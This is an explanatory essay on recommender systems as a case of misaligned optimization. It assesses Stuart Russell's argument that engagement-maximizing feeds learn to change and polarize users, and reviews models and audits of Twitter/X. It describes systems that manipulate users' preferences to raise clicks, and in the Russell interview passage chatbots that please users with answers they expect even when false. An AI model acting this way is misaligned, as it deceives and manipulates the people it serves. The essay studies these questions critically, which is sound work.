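# Recommender systems as a case of misaligned optimization

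## Russell's argument and how recommender systems work

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. The systems with the widest reach fill social media feeds. They rely mostly on a model that uses what a person has clicked on and watched to predict how that person will respond to each new item. The items with the best predicted responses go to the top. The recorded responses are called engagement, and they include clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits.

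Some AI researchers hold that recommender systems are already a case of misaligned optimization, meaning that they are good at pursuing an objective that differs from the interests they ought to serve. Part of the dispute is whose interests those are, because users mostly do not pay for their feeds. Google, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter earn their revenue from advertisers who want to reach those users, as the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram notes in *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*.

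The best-known version of the claim comes from Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. He makes it in a short passage of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on how to keep AI under human control, and the philosophy blogger Bradley Murray reprints the passage in *Algorithms That Change Us*. Russell writes that designers typically build content-selection algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on the items presented. He argues that the way to do this is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like to click on. A predictable user will click on what the system sends, and clicks bring revenue. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and that the algorithm,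 "like any rational entity", learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind. He lists consequences including the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, though he acknowledges that some people helped bring these about.

Predictability raises revenue when the system can find something that a user will almost certainly click on. A user who predictably clicks on nothing is worth nothing to the platform. Suppose there are ten topics, and one user clicks on 30% of posts whatever the topic, while a second clicks on 90% of posts about one topic and ignores the other nine. If the system chose topics at random, the second user would click only 9% of the time. But a system that has learned the second user's habit will show only that one topic and get three times as many clicks as it could from the first user. Turning the first kind of user into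 the second would therefore raise click-through, provided the system didn't lose too many clicks in the process.

This reasoning applies to predictable users whatever their interests, political or not. Someone who watches only videos about ultramarathons would serve the system's objective just as well as someone who reads only about a stolen election. Russell separately claims that political extremists are more predictable than other users, but the rest of his argument would hold even if that were false. The book supports the claim with little more than an aside, in which Russell says there may be a category of articles that die-hard centrists reliably click on, but it is hard to imagine what it would contain.

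Russell uses feeds to illustrate a broader criticism of how his field defines success. Under what he calls the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize. Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they substitute a proxy, a measurable quantity that they hope will rise and fall with it. Clicks, for example, are a proxy for a user's interest or satisfaction. Rohin Shah's summary of the book for the *Alignment Newsletter* places the feed example directly after Russell's warning that a machine's persistent pursuit of a wrong objective leads to outcomes people will not like. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold without considering that this would include his food and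 his daughter.

Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from human behaviour. A standard feed also learns from behaviour, but it treats the click as the goal itself, whereas Russell's machine would treat it as evidence, possibly poor evidence, of what the person wants. Since preferences are not fixed, such a machine could still make its task easier by changing them. When Quanta Magazine raised this problem with him in January 2020, Russell suggested that machines should also learn people's "meta-preferences", their views about which ways of changing a preference are acceptable.

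### How Russell has restated it

YouTube soon became the main example used when the argument was repeated. In its description of a podcast interview with Russell about the book, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote that YouTube's recommender had "reportedly" nudged users towards extreme political views because this made them easier to retain. Quanta called YouTube the most alarming example of misaligned AI and said that the problem had arrived far sooner than expected. Its evidence dated from around 2018, when a researcher who had watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies was recommended white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Russell's claim is that users' wants changed, but these observations show only what YouTube recommended.

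In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but he was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. Making people more predictable seemed hard to him, and he thought that noise and the simpler gain from showing people what they already like would each swamp any gain from it.

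Russell continued to make this argument publicly that autumn. In October 2021 he told the Guardian that the danger was "unfolding now" and that the algorithms manipulate and even brainwash users so that their choices become easier to predict (Davis, 2021, *'Yeah, we're spooked'*). He used the example again in that year's Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series. According to the New Statesman's review (2021), he said in the lectures that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable", whereas in the book he wrote that they "tend to be".

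Russell was much more guarded in a podcast for the World Economic Forum soon after the lectures. Asked how AI drives polarization, he said that nobody outside the companies knows, because the records of trillions of interactions a week are "in the vaults of the social media companies". He described the data that researchers could analyse as suggestive but "not conclusive". He still said that the algorithms had learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built", but he also gave human beings a larger part. He said that clickbait and disinformation businesses had discovered how quickly a feed can move people through hundreds of small nudges a day, and had hijacked the process for their own ends. He considered polarization a by-product that the platforms had not intended.

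Russell gave the most careful version of his argument to the US Senate in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) says that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommenders maximize engagement by changing users' behaviour over a long period until it is more predictable. In support, he cites a 2022 paper he wrote with Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan. He appeals to "common sense" for the step from predictability to extremism, and he expects greater polarization among users but does not mention fascism or NATO. He also told the senators that researchers could not run large-scale experiments to test the hypothesis, because the companies were secretive and did not deal with outside scientists in good faith.

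*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared five months later for a Senate forum on AI risk in December, drops the qualifiers. It presents recommenders as an early example of the King Midas problem and says that "they learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". The statement says it draws on the July testimony, so a charitable reader could assume that the qualifiers still apply. But someone who read only the December text would not know that the evidence consisted of models and simulations.

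So for a time Russell was more cautious about the evidence for the claim, but he then went back to stating it as fact. He described the same mechanism throughout and, if anything, now states his wider thesis about fixed objectives more strongly. The title of The Information's October 2026 interview with him, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, summarizes his view. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same interview, says he regrets using the word "alignment" because it leads people to think a machine could know exactly what they want. The July 2023 wording is the fairest to test because it separates what a model implies from what anyone has observed on a platform.

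### How a feed is built

Russell's passage describes a system that maximizes only clicks. Large social media feeds usually combine many predictions, and how they combine them matters for deciding who or what is at fault.

When someone opens an app, the platform may have many millions of posts it could show. Scoring them all with a large model would take too long, so fast and fairly crude routines first gather a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. These might be recent posts from accounts the person follows, posts that people with similar histories responded to, and posts that are currently popular. Filters remove posts the person has already seen or that break the platform's rules.

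A more elaborate model then estimates separate probabilities that the user will like each candidate post, comment on it, share it, watch it to the end, or hide it. Engineers train the model on past records, each of which pairs facts about a user, a post and the occasion with what the user did next. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit those records.

To put the posts in order, the system has to turn these numbers into one. The usual method is a weighted sum:

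score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

with one term for each kind of action. The post with the highest score goes first. Further rules may then shuffle the result, for instance to keep one author from filling the screen, and the platform inserts its advertisements.

A hypothetical case with two posts and two actions shows how much depends on the weights. Post A is a pleasant photograph that many people like and few discuss, and Post B is an argument.

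| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, both weights 1 | Score, like 1 and comment 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

The photograph scores slightly higher with equal weights, but the argument scores more than three times as high when comments are weighted 15. The order flips as soon as a comment counts for more than one and a half likes. Weights can also be negative. Suppose that 2% of users would hide the argument and 0.1% would hide the photograph, and that the platform gives hiding a weight of −30. The argument's score then falls by 0.60 to 0.19, and the photograph's falls by 0.03 to 0.22, so the photograph ranks first again.

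The model learns the probabilities from data, but people set the weights. In the example, the model's predictions for the two posts never changed. A more accurate model would not have corrected the ranking, because even a perfect forecast of likes and comments doesn't determine how much a comment should count. Company staff decide that, as Facebook's did when they chose new weights in 2018. "The algorithm maximizes engagement" therefore describes both a model that predicts behaviour and a decision by people about which behaviour to reward.

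### Systems that look one step ahead and systems that look further

The score in the example is based on the user's predicted response to the post on the screen. A recommender that works like this is myopic, meaning that it picks each item for the immediate response it predicts and ignores any later effect on the user. A long-horizon system instead optimizes total engagement over many future interactions. Designers usually build one with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that raise total reward over time.

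A myopic system and a long-horizon system can make different recommendations to the same user. Suppose a stand-alone comedy clip has a 0.30 chance of a click each time the user visits. The first episode of a series has only a 0.20 chance, but showing it raises the chance of a click on each later visit to 0.40, because there are now further episodes to offer. A myopic system shows the clip every time and averages three clicks over ten visits. A long-horizon system that has learned the pattern opens with the episode and averages 3.8. The extra clicks need not come from anything sinister. The user may have discovered the series without undergoing a preference shift, which is a change in what a person wants.

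Russell's argument is about systems that optimize over a long horizon. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, he explained that the algorithm represents a person simply as a click history, perhaps the last hundred or thousand items and whether the person clicked on each. The algorithm learns a "policy", a rule for choosing the next item based on that history, to maximize the long-term rate of clicking. He compared this to planning a trip to San Francisco, which begins with getting out of one's chair, a step that is useful only because of where it leads. He said the algorithm plans this way "just because of the way the algorithm is constructed".

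That fairly describes a recommender trained by reinforcement learning over long sequences, and YouTube and Facebook have both experimented with reinforcement learning. It doesn't describe a recommender that maximizes a weighted sum of immediate responses, because the sum has no term for what the user will be like next month. Such a system can still change people, just as reading many crime reports can make someone fearful without any editor intending it. But the change would be a side effect, since steering towards it wouldn't increase the sum the system maximizes.

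The distinction is also less clear on real platforms. A weighted sum can include the predicted chance that the user comes back tomorrow. Companies compare versions of a ranking system on live users for weeks and keep the version that gets more engagement. If one version did better because it slowly changed its users, staff could select it without any person or algorithm having planned the change.

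### The argument in six steps

Put together from the book and the later statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. Platforms rank their feeds to maximize engagement.
2. Engagement departs from users' interests.
3. A system that maximizes engagement can gain by changing its users.
4. Deployed systems have changed users in this way.
5. The fault lies in the objective that people gave the machine.
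6. So misaligned optimization has already happened, and a more capable optimizer would do worse.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Step (1) is about how companies build and tune their products. It is roughly right, though few feeds maximize engagement alone, because of negative weights and content rules. Step (2) is about people, and can be tested by comparing what they click on with what they say they want. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of this kind, which found that the "For You" feed on X treats outrage as a sign of interest and shows users more content that provokes it. Step (3) is theoretical, so a model or simulation can establish it without platform data. Step (4) is a historical claim, which a simulation can't establish.

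A weaker argument uses only (1), (2) and (5). If feeds pursue engagement, engagement is a poor proxy for what is good for users, and the choice of proxy is to blame, then feeds have been serving the wrong goal even if they haven't changed any user's tastes or opinions. That would be a real but familiar failure, like schools teaching to the test. Russell's version is alarming because it adds (3) and (4), in which the system improves its score by changing the user.

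The words "in this way" in step (4) matter because, even if feeds had made many people more extreme, there would be two possible explanations. Extreme posts may simply get more clicks today, in which case a myopic system would promote them and any radicalization would be an accident. Or the system may have learned that showing such posts now leads to more clicks later, because it changes the people who see them. Russell describes only the second. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether training would still have produced a system that promotes extreme posts if those posts left everyone's views unchanged. If so, their effect on users does not explain why the system shows them.

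A critic could use Russell's own account against step (5). On the podcast he gave the platforms the benefit of the doubt about their intentions, but he also said that an algorithm which earns billions creates strong pressure not to change it, and that the company protects the revenue, consciously or not. The critic can argue that the objective is then no longer a mistake, because the people who set it have seen the results and kept it, and the machine is doing what its owners want.

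Step (6) makes both a judgment about the past and a forecast. Russell said in the same interview that present recommenders do not know that human beings exist. Later systems that know about minds and their particular weaknesses could manipulate people much more effectively, which led him to something like a paradox, as he called it, "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, he makes a related complaint about chatbots, which in his view learn during training to please users by giving the answers they expect, even when those answers are false. The forecast depends on (3) and hardly at all on (4). If today's feeds turned out to be too crude to change anyone's preferences, Russell would lose his precedent, but he would still have reason to worry that a system with a better model of human psychology might change them.

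## Whether engagement measures what users want

Step (2) of the argument is the claim that engagement departs from users' interests. Whether this is true may depend on what "interests" means. The word has at least four meanings, and a feed can serve a user's interests in one sense while failing to serve them in another.

Suppose someone is in bed at midnight, watching one video after another of strangers arguing. Judged by her choices in the moment, she is getting what she wants, since she could stop at any time and doesn't. If a survey asked whether she wanted more of these videos, she might say no, which would be her stated preference. On reflection, she might endorse watching a few of them, but not at midnight. Her welfare, meaning how well her life goes, is separate from all three and may depend mostly on the sleep she is losing, even if she never connects the lost sleep with the videos.

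Engagement records only what people choose in the moment. Economists call inferring what people want from what they choose "revealed preference", and there are good reasons to do so. Someone who has watched cooking videos every evening for a year very probably likes cooking videos. People lose nothing by answering a survey inaccurately, and they can use their answers to describe the person they would like to be. So a gap between clicks and survey answers doesn't by itself show that the clicks are misleading.

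Still, users themselves seem to recognize a gap between what they engage with and what they want. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the posts that tend to draw engagement from the posts that an ideal feed should put first. They weighed trustworthiness against relevance. They also judged a feed as a whole, for instance by its balance of perspectives, which a click on a single post does not measure.

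### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how people's choices can mislead others about what they want. It begins with a party guest who finds that he has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. His host could conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it away. If the bowl had held salad, he might have welcomed a refill.

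Their model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self, which they call system 1, reacts to whatever is on the screen. If a post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. The deliberating self, system 2, decides whether to stay only when a post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

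Four numbers describe a visit. The average post is worth v to the deliberating self, and the same amount of time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each post there is a probability q that the deliberating self still has something to gain from continuing. And there is a probability p that any given post grabs the impulsive self, a property that Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". A visit then has two phases. In the first the user gains v − W per post, for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. In the second the deliberating self has had enough, but the user stays for another p/(1 − p) posts on average and loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives:

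expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness enters the two formulas with opposite signs. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, then raising p has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

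A company that tuned p to get the longest visits would settle on 20 posts, where the user gains nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same result holds whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies. Just beyond that point, the deliberating self expects to lose by visiting, so the user abruptly deletes the app. Until then, the company would see engagement rise steadily, and the user would be one of its heaviest.

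But engagement can also rise because the posts get better. Suppose p stays at zero and q rises to about 0.93, so the deliberating self's interest lasts longer. The user then views 14 posts and gets a value of 14, whereas the 14-post visit in the table was worth only 6. A company that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish between the two.

Most changes to a feed probably mix the two effects, since a funnier video is often both more enjoyable and harder to turn off. The model covers this case by letting v rise with p. If v goes from 2 towards 2.4 as p goes from 0 towards 1, the user does best at p = 0.5, where a visit is worth 11. Visits are longest at a p of about 0.93, where the user again gets nothing. A company that raised p to increase engagement would therefore help its users until p reached 0.5 and harm them beyond that.

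The company in this model tries to make its users happy and has no advertisers to please. It goes wrong because it assumes that what users do shows what they prefer. The users' tastes never change, so the model supports step (2) but not the later claim that feeds alter what people want.

Two assumptions are open to question. The first is that the deliberating self's preferences are the real ones. This is a natural way to describe hours that users regret, but people can also regret having too little fun, and a critic might ask why the impulsive self's enjoyment should count for nothing. The second is that the deliberating self correctly predicts what a visit will be worth, which is why value never falls below zero in the table. A user who always expects to stay for five minutes and always stays for an hour could keep visiting even though the visits leave them worse off.

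Kleinberg and colleagues accept that longer visits can mean happier users when p is zero, as a defender of revealed preference would expect, so they don't argue for ignoring engagement. They argue that a company needs other information to find out whether it is serving chips or salad, and that even a small amount could help. They mention experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. The participants appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier, which suggests that at least some of what social media offers is chips. How much of people's use comes from habit and poor self-control is an empirical question that comes up again with the evidence on compulsive use.

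### What happens to the things an objective omits

A feed's objective can also go wrong by leaving something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about what happens when a machine maximizes some of the things a person cares about and ignores the rest, and use content recommendation as their worked example.

In this model, the world is described by a list of attributes, and the person, called the principal, always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The machine has a fixed objective that rewards some but not all of the attributes, and it keeps improving its score as far as the world allows. If at least one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough, full optimization eventually pushes the principal's utility below any given level, however low.

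The further condition is, loosely, that a state of the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. In well-behaved cases, diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition, because each additional unit of an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it takes up. The result doesn't depend on which attributes the designer picked or on how the machine searches. Leaving resources in an attribute that the machine's objective omits does nothing to improve its score on that objective.

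The four attributes in the recommender example are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is their sum. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the squares of the four attributes to add up to no more than 100. The designer can measure revenue and, with some effort, quality, so the system maximizes those two.

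Suppose the feed starts out in chronological order, with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and quality, total utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. Anyone who checked on the project during this period would have called it a success. But the system's score counts only revenue and quality, so it continues until those are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Total utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the system's score has risen the whole way, from 2 to 14.1.

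The loss in this example is modest because pushing diversity or well-being below zero gains nothing. The theorem's conclusion that utility can fall without limit requires an omitted attribute that can keep getting worse while freeing up resources the machine can use. It is not obvious that a feed has such an attribute, since users can leave the platform and its engineers can rank only the posts that people have written.

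Applying the theorem to step (2) raises a second difficulty. The principal here is the designer, who wants revenue as well as healthy communities. If a company cares only about revenue, then revenue is a complete objective for the company and the theorem doesn't apply. A result about users would require treating them as the principal, but they never chose the objective.

The theorem also covers only objectives that stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the principal can keep gaining if she revises the objective often enough, each time rewarding the attributes that matter most to her at that moment, and if the machine doesn't waste resources or move too fast for her to react. Companies do retune their feeds, but whether this helps users depends on whether anyone is watching the attributes the objective omits, which are usually hard to measure. The same problem arises outside software,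 and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects it with older work in economics on employers who pay for what they can measure and get workers who neglect everything else.

### Twitter's feed compared with what users asked for

These models show that engagement can diverge from users' interests. To find out whether it does in practice, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023, a few months before it became X, for their paper *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Two of the team, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, also worked with Russell on the 2022 paper that he cited to the Senate.

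The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The team also gathered the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. This design separates the effects of the algorithm from the effects of whom a user follows, which many earlier studies had not done.

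Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it raised engagement while barely improving the feed by users' own account.

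The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants said they felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading them. The survey was taken on a single occasion, so it didn't measure whether these reactions last.

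Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's list. A platform that gave users what they asked for might therefore make their feeds more comfortable but narrower. Someone who thinks it is in people's interest to hear their opponents will not want to equate interests with stated preferences.

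The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row is not much like scrolling. The third list was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the algorithm, and the analysis of it was exploratory. Even so, the results partly contradict both sides. The 2023 feed was not broadly at odds with what its users said they wanted, but it did fail them on politics, the subject Russell worries about most.

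### X's feed compared with users' values

A stated preference about a single tweet may itself be fairly impulsive. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to what people care about by starting from their values. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each post expressed each value on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers then ranked posts by a weighted sum, as platforms do, but applied the weights to values instead of predicted clicks and comments.

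In the first experiment, 141 X users filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. Each then compared two unlabelled versions of their feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and tried to identify which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 users set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognized the resulting feed in 72.6% of trials if they had moved one slider and in 61.5% if they had moved more than one.

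The figure that bears most directly on step (2) comes from 47 people in the second experiment who could adjust all 19 sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the order produced by these people's weights with X's order, using Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.06, so X's order was practically unrelated to the one the users' chosen values would give. Pleasure and novelty were the values most strongly present in X's feeds, and personally focused values were well ahead of socially focused ones. When people re-ranked their own feeds, posts expressing concern for others gained much more than posts about status and wealth.

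Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. That goes a little beyond what a tau near zero shows. It means that the two orders are unrelated, but an order based on how recent or how funny the posts were might have been unrelated too. X had also already selected all the posts, so the comparison leaves out whatever it did to match users' values at that stage. Finally, participants had to recognize a feed rather than say whether they preferred it, and someone who cares deeply about equality may still open X to find out the football scores.

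*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, addresses one of these problems. It compared the algorithmic "For You" feed with the "Following" feed of accounts users chose. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the sample was 715 active users in September and October 2024, matched to the American population by quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be promoted into "For You" than posts that agreed with them. The selection therefore ran against users' values, which is a stronger finding than an absence of correlation.

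The likely cause is how X's algorithm weights different kinds of engagement. In an article republished by Fast Company Middle East, the researchers explain that people mostly like posts they agree with but often reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm weights a reply much more heavily than a like. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, according to Slashdot's summary of the 404 Media article (2026). The promoted posts clashed with users' values over four times more for Democrats than for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to.

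The problem here is bad evidence about preferences, not weak self-control. A person may write an angry reply after careful thought and be glad she did, without wanting ten more posts like the one that provoked her. The two-selves model doesn't cover her case, but a platform that counts replies as interest will still misread her. In its account of the study, Stanford HAI goes further and claims that the algorithm drifts further from what users care about as it gets better at reading behaviour. A comparison of two feeds in one autumn can't establish such a trend. An algorithm that got better at reading behaviour could just as well learn to tell an angry reply from a friendly one.

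### Surveys, retention and the cost of leaving alone

Companies can answer that, besides counting clicks and replies, they survey users about their satisfaction and track retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Both should be better evidence than a click. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberating self decides whether to return, so a feed that people regret will eventually drive them away.

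Few users answer surveys. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, whether through surveys or "do not recommend" buttons, so engagement remains the main target. A company can train a model to predict how users would have answered, but the model will have only a small number of replies to learn from, compared with an enormous number of clicks.

Retention data is plentiful but coarse. A user in the two-selves model comes back whenever a visit is worth anything to her, so in the table above she returns as reliably when a visit is worth 1 as when it is worth 10. Milli and colleagues had expected retention to protect users. They reasoned that Twitter tested its algorithms for retention and that people return to what makes them feel good, so they predicted that the tweets those algorithms chose would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers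 reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Of the team's five main predictions, only this one failed.

Even a well-considered decision to stay on a platform may not show that it is good for its users. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth ran experiments with American college students, with real money at stake. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, and $47 to give up Instagram. By standard economic reasoning, the platforms were worth a good deal to them. But the average student was willing to pay $28 to have fellow students' TikTok accounts deactivated along with their own, and $10 for the same on Instagram.

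The two answers are consistent. Someone who is the only one without TikTok misses what everyone else is talking about, but this disadvantage disappears if everyone leaves together. So people stay on a platform partly to avoid a harm that its own popularity creates, and their staying is counted as a success when platforms measure retention. However, college students are not typical users, and the finding is about whether a platform exists rather than how it orders its posts. A chronological feed could keep people on a platform for the same reason. The study weakens the argument that users must be satisfied because they stay, but it is not evidence against ranking by engagement.

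### Whether users can train their feeds

Another reply is that users can correct the feed themselves. If a feed learns from what people do, they can teach it by skipping what they don't want to see again. Many users already try to influence their feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe users who form theories about how the algorithm works and deliberately like other posts, hoping to see fewer unwanted ones.

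Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this can succeed. The user again has two selves, but here the deliberating self decides whether to start on an item and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it. The algorithm maximizes total time spent. It has no direct information about what kind of user it is serving, so it starts from what is common among users and updates as this user accepts or refuses items.

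One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. If enough other listeners want the singer, the algorithm will play the singer's songs by default. She can refuse these songs so that the algorithm learns what sort of listener she is, but she gets nothing from the ones she refuses. If a calm track is worth 1 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 0.8, she gives up 0.8 now to gain an extra 0.2 on every track after that.

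Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. Shirali measures this by an effective horizon, roughly the number of future interactions that carry weight in her decision, and shows that she will refuse only if

horizon > value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

With these numbers the threshold is 1/0.2, or 5 interactions. A listener with a longer horizon takes a brief loss to get calm music from then on, while one with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, which confirms the algorithm's prediction about her. If the singer's songs were worth 0.95 to her, she would lose only 0.05 per track by accepting them, and the threshold would rise to 20. The smaller the loss per track, the longer the horizon a listener needs for training the feed to be worthwhile, but small losses can add up over years of use.

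The threshold applies to users with minority tastes. When enough users share a preference, the algorithm's default is easier to shift, and they can do it without foresight. The model also assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each kind of user behaves. Real users are less sure of their own preferences and of how the algorithm works, so training a feed is probably harder than the formula implies.

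A small design change makes it easier for the listener to show the algorithm what she wants. Suppose she can press a button that gives her no benefit and takes a little effort, valued at 0.05, and suppose the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm ones. In Shirali's model, she now presses the button when the singer comes on and no longer has to refuse every one of the singer's songs. The threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.25. If pressing the button took no effort, people who were happy with the singer might press it too, and the algorithm would learn nothing from it.

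But the algorithm only maximizes her listening time, so the button works only if she also turns down slightly more than half of the singer's songs, enough that calm music becomes the better way to keep her listening. If she pressed the button and then played every song anyway, the algorithm would not change what it plays.

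## What counts as changing or manipulating a preference

The listener in Shirali's model and the scroller with two selves both have fixed tastes. Steps (3) and (4) of the argument drop that assumption. The claims are that a system that maximizes engagement can gain by changing what people want, and that deployed systems have done so. Testing either claim requires distinguishing a change in what someone wants from other reasons they might start clicking on different things.

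Suppose a man who never used to watch chess videos now watches one every evening. At least five things could have changed.

| What changed | Why he now clicks | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| What is on offer | The app used to show him no chess, and now it does | He would have clicked a year ago if the app had shown him the same videos |
| Information | He has found out that one presenter is very funny | A tip from a friend would have had the same effect |
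| Habit | He taps the first video after dinner without thinking | A week's holiday ends it, and he doesn't miss it |
| Opinion | He has come to believe that chess prevents dementia | He stops when a doctor tells him otherwise |
| Preference | He enjoys chess more than he used to, compared with the alternatives | He still picks chess when the offer, the facts and the routine are as they were |

Only the last is a preference shift. Freitas-Groff's example of the new channel belongs in the second row. Someone who discovers a channel becomes more likely to click on its later videos, so a system can gain by introducing viewers to it. But the viewer would have clicked just as readily a year earlier if he had known about the channel. Freitas-Groff took Russell to be making the stronger claim that algorithms change what people want even when their information and surroundings stay the same.

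Researchers often use "preference" more loosely. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that "brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something", which includes habits and emotional reactions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, combines everything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions, into a single "cognitive state". This simplifies the mathematics, but a result about "preference change" in this sense could also describe someone who had only come to believe a false report. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses separate variables for beliefs and preferences, but allows each to depend on the other.

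The difference matters most in politics. A woman who comes to believe that the other side stole an election may start wanting to overturn the result, although her underlying wish, that the real winner should govern, hasn't changed. If good evidence restored her old belief, she would stop wanting to overturn the result. Evidence about vote counts would do much less to change the attitude of someone who had come to hate the other party. So a study finding that a feed changed its users' opinions supports step (4) only on the looser meaning of "preference".

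A change in what a recommender shows people can also change what they prefer. Slides for Ashton and Franklin's *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (2022) mention the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like a type of content more as they see more of it. Repeated exposure doesn't necessarily change preferences, though. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, a 17-year-old says her feed showed her prom posts every time she refreshed it, and she doesn't think they changed how she feels about prom. She could be wrong, but a repetitive feed doesn't prove that its user's tastes have shifted.

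A click counts the same toward an engagement objective whichever row of the table explains it, and it looks the same in the platform's records. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that this makes it hard to know whether a recommender has learned its users' preferences or changed them. Its predictions could become more accurate in either case.

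### What makes influence manipulative

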